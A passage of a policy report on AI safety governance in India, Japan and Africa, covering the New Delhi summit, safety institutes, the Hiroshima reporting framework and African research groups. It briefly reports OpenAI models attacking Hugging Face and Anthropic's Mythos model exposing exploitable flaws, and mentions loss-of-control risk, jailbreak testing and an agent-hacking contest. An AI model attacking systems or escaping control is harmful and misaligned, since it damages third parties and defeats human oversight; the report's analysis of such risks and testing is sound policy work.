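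*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second commitment the first of its kind, though it is not binding. Its value for severe risks depends on what companies evaluate. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages, while the South Centre describes it as ensuring that AI systems are effective in those languages. Under the South Centre's reading, a company could meet the commitment by showing that its model explains crop insurance well in Hindi, without checking whether Hindi prompts can bypass its safeguards. The safety institutes' joint tests suggest that checking the safeguards would reveal more.

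Signatories are supposed to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process. India's main achievement with the frontier companies therefore relies partly on a reporting scheme that came out of Japan's G7 presidency.

### Dilution or a fairer agenda

Supporters of the New Delhi agenda think it corrected an imbalance. The South Centre argues that earlier high-level meetings sidelined many developing countries' priorities and that India made them central. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

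Abhishek Singh, who then led the government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke at a summit session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He accepted that frontier AI poses risks and cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, but he thought that identifying risks was not enough. Countries also needed the technical means to detect them, and most existing benchmarks were in English. On this view, New Delhi moved on from identifying risks to working out how to detect them.

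The opposing complaint predates the New Delhi summit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the 2025 Paris summit a missed opportunity because governments were not treating the pace of AI with enough urgency. The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. DGA Group, a consultancy, notes that AI safety was a core theme at Bletchley but not in New Delhi.

The phrase "theoretical hazards" looked dated by July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. By October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, was citing that attack and Anthropic's Mythos model as reasons why AI needed proper regulation and guardrails (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The same month, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for ways to stop AI systems that go out of control (NDTV Profit, 2026, *AI Law In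 The Works*). The declaration from the summit his government had hosted eight months earlier did not include this idea.

A stronger declaration would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, since the summits have no system for checking promises. Leaving out severe risks did harm in a less direct way. About 90 governments spent a week on AI without agreeing on anything about its most serious dangers, and many have no other forum where they could do so.

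Discussion of the subject resumed on 9 November 2026, when President Macron brought together a much smaller group of about 50 participants to discuss AI security. The French list in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) includes leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, along with the American treasury secretary, but none from India or China.

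The New Delhi Declaration diluted attention to severe risks, at least in its main text. It is less clear whether the result was fairer. The summit's subjects were closer to what developing countries had asked for, but Hickok and colleagues found that the wider participation had little connection to the decisions. They note that the lasting image of the summit was the Indian prime minister holding hands with technology executives, mostly from American companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that people who had hoped for a real shift in power towards middle-sized countries left with mixed feelings.

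### India's guidelines and its planned law

At the start of 2026, India had no AI law and no plans for one. In November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued AI Governance Guidelines with seven principles, recommendations in six areas and a timetable for action. The guidelines create no new legal obligations. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the approach was to use existing legislation wherever possible, and the government's chief scientific adviser summed it up as "Do No Harm", according to The Hans India's *India AI Governance guidelines to ensure safe, inclusive tech adoption unveiled*.

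Two bodies followed in April 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). The AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates ministries, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it. The committee is supposed to assess emerging capabilities and find gaps in regulation. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists two academics among the committee's members, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, along with representatives of three industry associations. The AI Governance and Economic Group plans to direct money to uses of AI that can show results within 12 to 18 months, with health care, farming and education first.

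On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* calls it the first formal step towards a law, though NDTV Profit notes that Vaishnaw gave no date for legislation and didn't say whether AI would get a separate law.

MeitY's consultation paper is late. In early December an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry kept having to update it, most recently to cover advanced models and new findings about encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). Under the plan, the central framework would set general principles and each sector's regulator would write the details. The telecoms regulator has already proposed that phone companies report serious AI failures.

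Regulation by sector works well for many ordinary harms, since a banking regulator understands loans better than MeitY does. It works less well for frontier models, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can threaten banks, hospitals and power stations at once. No single regulator has a reason to test the model itself, so testing would fall to an AI safety institute.

### The hub-and-spoke institute

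MeitY announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office sets the work and deals with government, while universities, companies and other partners carry out the research. Each partner sets up its own institute "cell" for the tasks it receives, according to the call for proposals that fundsforNGOs (2025) published.

This has advantages for India. Its experts are spread across many campuses, and testing in 22 official languages would be hard from one office in Delhi. It should also cost less than building a large laboratory. But a company may be reluctant to give an unreleased model to a dozen universities, so the hub would need its own secure computers and skilled testers for the most sensitive work.

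The institute has been slow to start. Sixteen months after the announcement, MeitY was still advertising for a director. Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026) lists "finalisation of its scope of work" among the duties. A second advertisement, Digital India Corporation's *General Manager* (2026), sought someone by 21 September to help with the institute's "establishment and build-out". In October, Shrivastava still spoke of its formal constitution as a future step. He said 13 projects were already in place under the mission's "safe and trusted AI" programme. The government's announced topics for such projects include deepfake detection, bias and *machine unlearning* (removing particular information from a trained model).

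Rudra Chaudhuri of Global Innovation Square, an Indian policy initiative, describes the consequences of the delay in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. No Indian body is dedicated to testing the models that companies release to Indian users, and the armed forces have to rely on suppliers' assurances. India takes part in most forums that are writing AI standards, but "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He thinks a good institute could set tests for developing countries generally, though the opportunity won't last long.

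His argument about evidence is persuasive, but he takes access for granted. An Indian institute could test open-weight models and public services from its first day, but it would need the developer's agreement, and perhaps the US government's, to test a frontier model before release.

### Research and computing in India

The best-known Indian university group in this area is the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads. His seat on the expert committee gives the centre an unusually direct route to the government. Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation under Urvashi Aneja, studies how AI works in clinics, schools and public services. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi works on law and policy. All three focus more on present harms than on loss of control, although IIT Madras and Digital Futures Lab helped found the network of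 Global South safety researchers that began at the summit.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks. His claim is too strong if bias counts as safety, because in 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, which tests language models for social stereotypes. The claim is closer to the truth for benchmarks of severe risks.

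Computing power in India is less scarce than it was. The IndiaAI Mission, which began in March 2024, has a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time. It offers start-ups and universities cheap time on more than 38,000 AI chips (Asianet Newsable, *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*, 2026). By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026).

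That is about 39,000 hours per project, nearly 70 times what the student in Lagos would need to retrain a small model to refuse harmful prompts in Yoruba. If 1% of the approved hours went to safety, that would be enough for about 160 projects like hers. The full 9.3 million hours would run 38,000 chips for only ten days, so the figure presumably leaves out the time set aside for companies building Indian models.

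The government's priorities therefore explain the shortage of Indian safety research better than a lack of money or computing hardware does. Safe and trusted AI is one of the mission's seven programmes and has 13 projects, while officials have identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries and departments, according to Financial Express' *58 centres of excellence, 543 data and AI labs* (2026). Young researchers can see that there are more jobs in applying AI than in safety research.

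### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan can get severe risks onto an agenda more easily because the G7 began discussing advanced AI while Japan chaired it. The Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Countries outside the G7 can support it through a Friends Group of around 50 members. In February 2026 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the New Delhi summit by video that the group's ministers would meet in Tokyo the following month (Jiji Press, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*).

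The process includes a reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Participating companies answer standard questions about how they identify and manage risks, what they disclose, how they govern their own work, how they label AI-generated content and what safety research they do. The OECD publishes the answers, but nobody inspects the companies to verify them. Companies that do not take part face no penalty.

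Even so, a common format has some value. If two developers describe how they test whether their models could help with biological weapons, an outsider can see which does more. A false public answer is also riskier for a company than silence. The benefits depend on who takes part. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a first analysis of reports from 20 organisations. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, only 25 companies had reported by the end of the first year.

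Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) says it is meant to bring in more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. It has more multiple-choice questions, and companies that build models now answer different questions from companies that build applications or only use AI.

These changes will probably raise the number of reports but may do little about future AI risks, because one good report from a frontier developer would matter more than a hundred from small firms that use chatbots. Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare but less informative, since a developer can tick "yes" for testing loss of control whether it spent an afternoon or a year on the tests.

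The OECD's next analysis will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. If the companies that signed in New Delhi have kept their promise on languages, some evidence should appear there.

### Japan's law and its AI Safety Institute

In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, which took full effect that September. The light-touch law has no fines. It puts the prime minister in charge of an AI strategy headquarters, requires a national plan, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies. The theory is that Japanese companies usually follow official guidance, so penalties are unnecessary. That may be right, but it is less reassuring about American or Chinese developers whose models people in Japan use.

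The Japanese government's aims are as much economic as protective. Takaichi said in December 2025 that AI "will dictate our national power" and promised to spend more than 1 trillion yen (about $6.4 billion), according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also did some of the most useful work in the safety institutes' joint tests, despite its small staff. It reportedly had about 30 staff in late 2025, and the government planned to double that. By comparison, the British institute has well over 100 technical staff.

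Thirty people can write guidance and join a shared exercise, but they would struggle to test every important model as it comes out. Such models came out quickly in 2026, and one alarmed the Japanese government.

### Cyberattack and loss of control in 2026

In May, Takaichi described finding the weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit as "a race against time", according to Jiji Press's *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. Japan's three largest banks were trying to get access to the model so they could find the flaws in their own systems first. The Financial Services Agency told banks that shutting down systems in advance should be an option if nothing else would stop an attack.

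Japan's alliance with the United States helped it secure a promise of early access to the Mythos AI model, but the United States can still withdraw allies' access to models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister on 12 May that the Japanese government and companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. A month later, the American directive that cut off foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models made no exception for Japan.

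At the Paris meeting on 9 November, Takaichi named loss of control as a security challenge alongside cyberattack, and few heads of government have been as explicit. In her statement, which ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces, she said Japan was reviewing its AI law and would use its institute's expertise to work with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information.

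Japan then declined to sign the meeting's final text, the Paris Call. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. Developers that signed also agreed to have ways to interrupt their systems, and governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any approach.

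Japan's refusal to sign the Paris Call seems odd, because the evaluations would draw on the work of the institutes' network, to which Japan belongs. The country's own legal review is one plausible explanation, since a government that hasn't decided how to supervise developers may not want to promise rules on liability. Takaichi also urged other countries to make more use of the Hiroshima Process, which a rival French text could weaken. Japan can still sign the call, which remains open.

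Japan also wants to host an AI summit. In December 2025 it was aiming for 2028, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028* (2025), but the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host that year's summit. Takaichi now says only that Japan will hold one "early".

### Japan's small alignment community

A few Japanese groups have worked on long-term risks for years. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015, promotes research on human-like general AI modelled on the brain. Its chairman, Hiroshi Yamakawa, writes about how people could live safely alongside such AI. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), founded in 2023, tries to connect Japanese researchers with alignment research abroad. AI Safety Tokyo runs discussions in English. Researchers in Tokyo hosted a technical AI safety conference with speakers from overseas in 2024 and again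 in 2025.

Larger institutions mostly approach safety through language technology. The National Institute of Informatics leads a project to build open Japanese language models, and researchers connected with it have written questions and example answers to train such models to respond safely in Japanese. This work is useful against jailbreaking, though its purpose is ordinary safety.

The community is small enough that most members know each other, so a visitor can easily meet the right people. Its small size also means that a few departures could end a line of work, and doctoral students may struggle to find a supervisor.

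### How the two compare

The paper counts in the table come from Zeng's index and The Economist.

| | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 784 | 604 |
| First-author papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 28 | 76 |
| Public money for AI | about $1.25 billion over five years | more than $6 billion |
| AI safety institute | Announced in January 2025, not formally set up by October 2026 | Working since February 2024 |
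| Rules | Voluntary guidelines, with a consultation paper delayed | Promotion law without fines, under review |
| Member of the institutes' network | No | Yes |
| Member of WAICO | No | No |

India has nearly twelve times Japan's population, so per person Japan produces about nine times as many safety papers and over 30 times as many NeurIPS papers. Work on privacy and data security may also account for much of India's lead in the first row.

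Neither country builds a frontier model. India is supporting 20 proposals for domestic models, including eight for small models, and wants them to work well in Indian languages. Japanese companies also concentrate on models that suit Japan's language and industries. Neither government would therefore add much to the coverage argument by signing an agreement. Both can contribute information, and Japan has already done so.

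India's and Japan's relations with Washington are more alike than the labels "insider" and "outsider" suggest. Fortune reported that during the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that already included Japan. But India places more importance than Japan on being able to act alone. Deccan Herald's *Amid US curbs on Anthropic models, India, France call for inclusive AI* (2026) reported that India and France announced a joint working group on AI governance in June, two days after the American order on Anthropic's models. Officials in New Delhi said the order showed the danger of depending on others' decisions.

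Krishnan has also warned that foreign companies' closed models could learn from Indian data. India is turning to open-weight models that it can run in India, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* (2026). Many of the best are Chinese, so using them to depend less on America could make India more reliant on China, with which it has a disputed border. India also relies on foreign chips, whichever model it chooses.

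Neither country is close to Beijing, but Japan's relations are worse than those of India, which at least sits with China in BRICS. At the G7 summit in June, Takaichi sought support against what she called Chinese economic coercion over critical minerals, according to Infobae's *Sanae Takaichi denuncia en el G7 la coerción económica de China* (2026). China still supplies about 60% of Japan's rare-earth imports. A Japanese official would therefore have trouble acting as a go-between on AI. Japanese scholars may find it easier, as they did at the 2019 workshop with British and Chinese colleagues.

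India wants a place in the AI talks between the United States and China. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to open a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava argued that India and other countries should help shape any resulting rules. India's population gives it a strong claim, but it will have little test evidence of its own to contribute until its institute opens.

### Working with Indian and Japanese researchers

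Foreign funders face a legal obstacle in India. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, a charity needs the Home Ministry's permission to receive money from abroad. Since 2020 the Act has also barred charities from passing any of that money to another organisation or spending more than 20% of it on administration.

Indian charities can't share out a foreign grant among other groups. If a foundation in London wanted to give $500,000 for tests run by an Indian charity and five smaller groups, it would have to make six separate grants, and each recipient would need its own permission. The rule is especially awkward for India because it has chosen a hub-and-spoke model for safety research. Some public institutions are exempt, and payment for a service under an ordinary commercial contract doesn't count as a foreign contribution, so buying a set of tests may be simpler than funding a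 programme.

In Japan, the difficulties are language and numbers. Officials usually change posts every two or three years, so a foreign researcher may have to start again with someone new just as a project becomes useful. A partner at a university or the institute can provide more continuity.

Outsiders have had some success in both countries. During the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative, an international group working on free expression and privacy, and the Centre for Communication Governance brought together more than 400 academics, officials, campaigners and company staff, and drew up recommendations for later meetings. Bhatia and colleagues credit years of research and advocacy for the companies' promise on languages. That is more than most summit side events achieve, though the promise has produced little public evidence so far.

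Outsiders have helped Japan by studying the Hiroshima framework. Brookings (2026) launched a report on it in January with the Center for Democracy and Technology, another American organisation. Four months later, the OECD released the simpler version of the framework. The OECD also ran its own pilot, so it is hard to tell how much the report influenced the changes.

Joint technical work leaves a clearer record. The multilingual tests identified specific failures in Japanese for developers to fix. The next project is a contest to find weaknesses in AI agents, which Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and MITRE, an American non-profit, will hold in Arlington, Virginia, on 16–17 December. According to 日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で* (2026), the first target is an agent that handles people's email.

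## African research hubs and AI risk

African governments have not invested in AI on the scale of India or Japan, so most of the continent's AI research has grown out of volunteer communities, universities and foreign grants. Only a few small groups, mainly in Kenya and South Africa, study future AI risks. The larger hubs work on training, language technology and practical uses of AI, although some of this work also helps with safety.

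### Training, languages and laboratories

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual meeting of African machine-learning researchers (*indaba* is a Zulu word for a gathering). Researchers founded it in 2017 and held the first meeting in Johannesburg, according to the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019). For the 2025 meeting in Kigali, 2,974 people applied and 988 attended, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026). The organisers awarded 390 travel grants. Local groups also ran 44 smaller events called IndabaX, which reached about 6,000 people. Grants for these events averaged $2,000, or about $15 per attendee.

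In 2025 the Indaba published its first full peer-reviewed proceedings, with 19 papers chosen from about 95. Many were about African languages, and others covered health, farming, climate and bias. IndabaX Nigeria received 176 papers in 2026 and accepted 32 (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, *Preface*, 2026), so one country's event drew more submissions than the continent-wide one had a year earlier.

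Masakhane, a community that builds language technology for African languages, began as an Indaba workshop and has run its own projects since 2019. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages. According to Digital Watch, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, said in New Delhi that the hub was building good datasets for 50 of them.

University and company laboratories overlap with these communities. Vukosi Marivate, for example, co-founded the Indaba and Lelapa AI, works on Masakhane and leads a data science group at the University of Pretoria, according to AMLD, a machine-learning conference. In 2024 Lelapa released InkubaLM, a small language model for five African languages. In 2019 Google opened a laboratory in Accra, where researchers have used satellite images to map buildings across the continent. IBM has had research laboratories in Nairobi since 2013 and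 in Johannesburg since 2016.

### How an African-language test works

In 2024, researchers from Masakhane and several universities released IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages. They built and used the mathematics part in four steps:

1. They took 250 school word problems from an existing English test.
2. People who speak each language translated the problems by hand.
3. The researchers gave the problems to a range of open-weight and commercial models and marked the answers.
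4. They used software to translate the problems back into English and tested the models again.

The fourth step helps explain the wrong answers. If a model fails a problem in Hausa but solves it after translation, it can do the mathematics but its Hausa is too weak. The models did much worse in the African languages than in English, and translating first closed part of the gap for some of the larger models. Developers could therefore get better results by improving either the model's Hausa or the translation software.

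Translating into English first can be dangerous in other uses, even if it raises a model's mathematics score. At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where the phrase a pregnant woman uses to say that her waters have broken literally translates as saying she has thrown away water. A health chatbot that relies on the English translation could miss an emergency.

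A safety test for such a chatbot would have to start with midwives, who know which phrases patients use. Clinicians would then mark the messages that need urgent referral. Suppose 20 of 200 test messages describe emergencies, and the model misses two of them but gets everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but it fails to refer one emergency in ten, so the test's designers would have to report missed emergencies separately.

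Most African languages are far from having either kind of test. Hussen and colleagues, in a paper that Deep Learning Indaba summarises, examined 20 models and found that they supported only 42 African languages, with four dominating. Counting languages exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a language with a few thousand speakers counts as much as Hausa. But support for a language may cover only its standard form. Chair pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Kiswahili very differently, so a model that is safe in textbook Kiswahili may fail with Nairobi slang.

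### Groups that study future risks

Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* describes the ILINA Program as an AI governance organisation based in Kenya. ILINA trains young African researchers to work on catastrophic risks from AI, and its founder, Cecil Abungu, has written on why developing countries should care about highly capable AI. ILINA has published criticism of the African Union's AI strategy. It sought money for stipends of $12,000 each on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. At one point it was $79,950 short of its goal, an amount that would fund six or seven researchers.

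The best-funded African safety group is probably the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town. The Canadian and British governments fund it, and the University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. It plans to offer an honours course in AI safety, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. Much of its current research concerns harm to women and girls, such as faked sexual images. AI Safety South Africa, a smaller Cape Town group, focuses more on future risks and runs courses for people who want to enter the field.

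Other groups are only just starting. Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a volunteer project that taught AI safety to 40 people from six countries in 2025, of whom 22 finished. As of late January 2026, it had raised none of the $5,000 it sought. CAIRN, another project on Manifund, aims to build the first African institution devoted mainly to frontier AI risk.

### Whether severe risk is a distraction

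African researchers disagree about how much attention severe risks deserve. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* criticizes global safety discussions for often concentrating on frontier risks and ignoring immediate harms in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further and argued that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI when people lack electricity.

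The complaint fits the Bletchley summit fairly well, but it fits recent summits much less. The New Delhi Declaration dropped severe risks without adding deepfakes or biased software, so it is doubtful that the two sets of issues ever competed for attention.

A second group of researchers thinks weak institutions and infrastructure make Africa more exposed to severe harm. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that existing vulnerabilities may make AI risks more severe in Africa, citing *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024). AI coding tools can help attackers break into government websites that already have weak security. Armed groups have attacked military bases in Nigeria and Mali, and might capture AI-enabled weapons in a later raid. Extremists already use AI to make propaganda.

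The exposure argument is strongest for cyberattacks. A bank in Nairobi runs much of the same software as one in Tokyo, but it probably has fewer people to repair the flaws that a new model finds. It would also be less likely to get early access to that model. But weak infrastructure can also limit damage, because a clinic with paper records can keep working when computers fail. Kenya, where people depend heavily on mobile payments, may be more exposed than a poorer country with less technology. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

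The paper's figure of about 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024 is inconclusive. Such totals usually include harmless automated probes, and they don't show how many of the threats involved AI.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) put present and future harms on one agenda. They distinguish *proximate* risks, such as disinformation and surveillance, from *structural* ones, such as the concentration of power and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. One kind of risk can worsen the other. If faked recordings weaken elections, voters and parliaments will find it harder to stop a company or government from using AI to gain power.

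They also reject the argument that safety is a luxury for countries that still lack clinics and electricity, because the harms that matter most to Africa have already begun and dependence on foreign technology becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. These are good reasons not to wait, but governments still have to divide a small staff between current harms and future risks. A ministry with two AI specialists can't assign both to election deepfakes and also send one to a meeting on loss of control. Work that helps with both kinds of risk, like the Kiswahili jailbreaking tests, is a sensible place to start.

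### What governments say

Iluobe and Selvan read AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union (AU), along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated every strategy's emphasis on development as high. Their safety ratings vary much more, as the nine countries with ratings for both strategies and speeches or statements show.

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
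|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, leaders emphasized safety less in public than officials did in their country's strategy. South Africa was the only country where leaders emphasized it more. Ethiopia has the largest gap, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." Some of the difference may come from the occasions, since a minister opening a technology fair is unlikely to dwell on danger.

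Even a high rating rarely means attention to severe risk. Nearly all the safety passages were about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria has a formal system for classifying risks, and Kenya's strategy covers the power of large platforms, but few governments discuss what more capable models might do.

Governments get little guidance from public opinion. The Global Center on AI Governance added questions about AI to a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans. About two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). "African views" of severe risk are therefore mostly those of a small number of specialists and officials.

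### The continental strategy and what followed

The AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The eleventh of its 15 action areas covers technical standards for safety and security, where the AU asks governments to develop rules for the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". The AU also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and an expert group on AI, peace and security. The strategy comes closer to addressing future risks than Okolo and Raji's summary suggests, although the AU can't make its members carry out any of it.

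The AU has since appointed the expert group. But Segun and colleagues were still calling for the annual conference in August 2025.

African governments and companies met in Kigali in April 2025 and produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. They proposed a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, companies and research, and an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work. Segun and colleagues note that the declaration contains little about safety.

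Most of the money donors have announced since then seems to have come through other channels. Google announced $37 million for AI in Africa in July 2025, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya among African nations to benefit from Google’s Sh904 million AI funding*. The package, which is less than a thousandth the size of the proposed fund, includes about $7 million for teaching and cybersecurity in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana, and $3 million for Masakhane.

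Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 authors, offered a more specific safety agenda. They proposed:

- rules based on human rights, with priority for the people most at risk
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for AI-made disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual AU forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years

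They support these proposals with a survey of government activity in 41 African countries. Only 11 showed any sign of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya had evidence from all three of government policy, government action and outside groups. The data are from November 2021 to November 2023, before most of the recent strategies, so more countries would probably qualify now. The standard for evidence was also low, since part of Kenya's was a plan that called for writing another plan.

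An AI safety institute is the most useful proposal for future risks, because somebody has to run tests and keep the results. Kenyan policymakers visited Britain in June 2024, and the exchange led to a recommendation for a Kenyan institute on the British model, according to the African Centre for Technology Studies. Fourteen months later, Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa. One institute for the continent would be cheaper than many national ones, but it would need computing power and, like India's institute, developers' permission to test their newest models.

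The early-warning system is riskier. Suppose it scans a million posts a day, 100 of which are dangerous fakes, and it catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Each day it would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones, and people would have to check them all, in dozens of languages. Governments could also misuse it. Segun and colleagues describe Uganda's use of facial recognition and a Nigerian attempt to get power to delete posts on Twitter, so they have good reason to want journalists and community groups involved.

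### African attendance in New Delhi

India's promise to put developing countries first at the New Delhi summit should have helped African governments influence the agenda. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation based in Uganda, found that few of their leaders attended. Only Mauritius and Seychelles sent heads of state, and only Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. African voices were largely missing from the high-level sessions, and the organisers gave African academics and civil society groups little role.

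Nalwoga counted 11 African endorsements of the declaration, one fewer than the official text lists. Even counting 12, only 22% of African states endorsed it, compared with about 54% of the other UN members. The gap is large for a voluntary text that cost nothing to sign. WAICO, which asks its members for annual contributions, had 13 African signatories by the end of July.

Nalwoga suggests that India consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. The declaration's emphasis on development makes a mismatch less likely, unless governments wanted money instead of principles. She also says that many governments can't afford to attend global policy meetings consistently. But India's embassies could have collected signatures without anyone travelling, so cost explains the absences better than the missing endorsements.

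Attendance also understates African influence because Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, which probably gave it more say over the results than a speech by its president would have.

### The Global South AI Safety Research Network

On the last day of the summit, researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to fill part of this gap. The session title used a different name, the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders are Digital Futures Lab and IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

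Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, called the network "timely but also late". He said he thought Kenya was the only member of the safety institutes' network from the Global South. This is right by most definitions, although Singapore, a rich country, also belongs to the G77 group of developing countries at the UN. Thigo represented Kenya when the institutes' network began in 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

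Thigo's main concern was who decides what safety means. A handful of institutions currently write the benchmarks, and so choose which harms to measure and what counts as a pass. Researchers in developing countries also lack computing power and people trained to attack models, and they usually have to test models without internal access. His point about access also applies to countries outside the network. He described the "global north" of AI as two countries and a few companies, which would leave much of Europe in the same position as Kenya.

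The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of how well language models serve doctors and other health workers

None of these is mainly about loss of control or weapons. The guidance on buying AI could still have a wide effect, because a government without an AI law can still refuse a product that fails a test. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. A company that lost a health ministry contract because its product failed a test would face such a penalty.

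The network has 15 members, including Masakhane's language hub and the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative. Some members, such as Cognizant's AI Lab, are American. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate. A small organisation in Nairobi that joined several of them could easily spend more time in their meetings than on testing models.

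By June 2026 the network had sent recommendations to the UN's Global Dialogue and announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which Thigo had suggested at the launch. Marivate is one of its two chairs, and the first edition should appear before the Geneva summit in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). In its submission to the UN, the network asked for independent testing instead of reliance on companies' own reports, and for explicit attention to the concentration of power. That is a reasonable start for four months, but the benchmarks will be a better test of whether the network is useful, because developers can't use a submission to fix a model.

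Marivate also sits on the UN Panel. His roles give the African research community a direct route into the UN's work, but they also show how few people it relies on. The paper by Segun and colleagues has 25 authors, including Abungu of ILINA, both leaders of the Cape Town hub, and Sumaya Nur Adan, who wrote the GovAI essay on including the Global South. If five or six of these people changed jobs, African participation in safety discussions would shrink noticeably.

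### Who pays, and whether it matters

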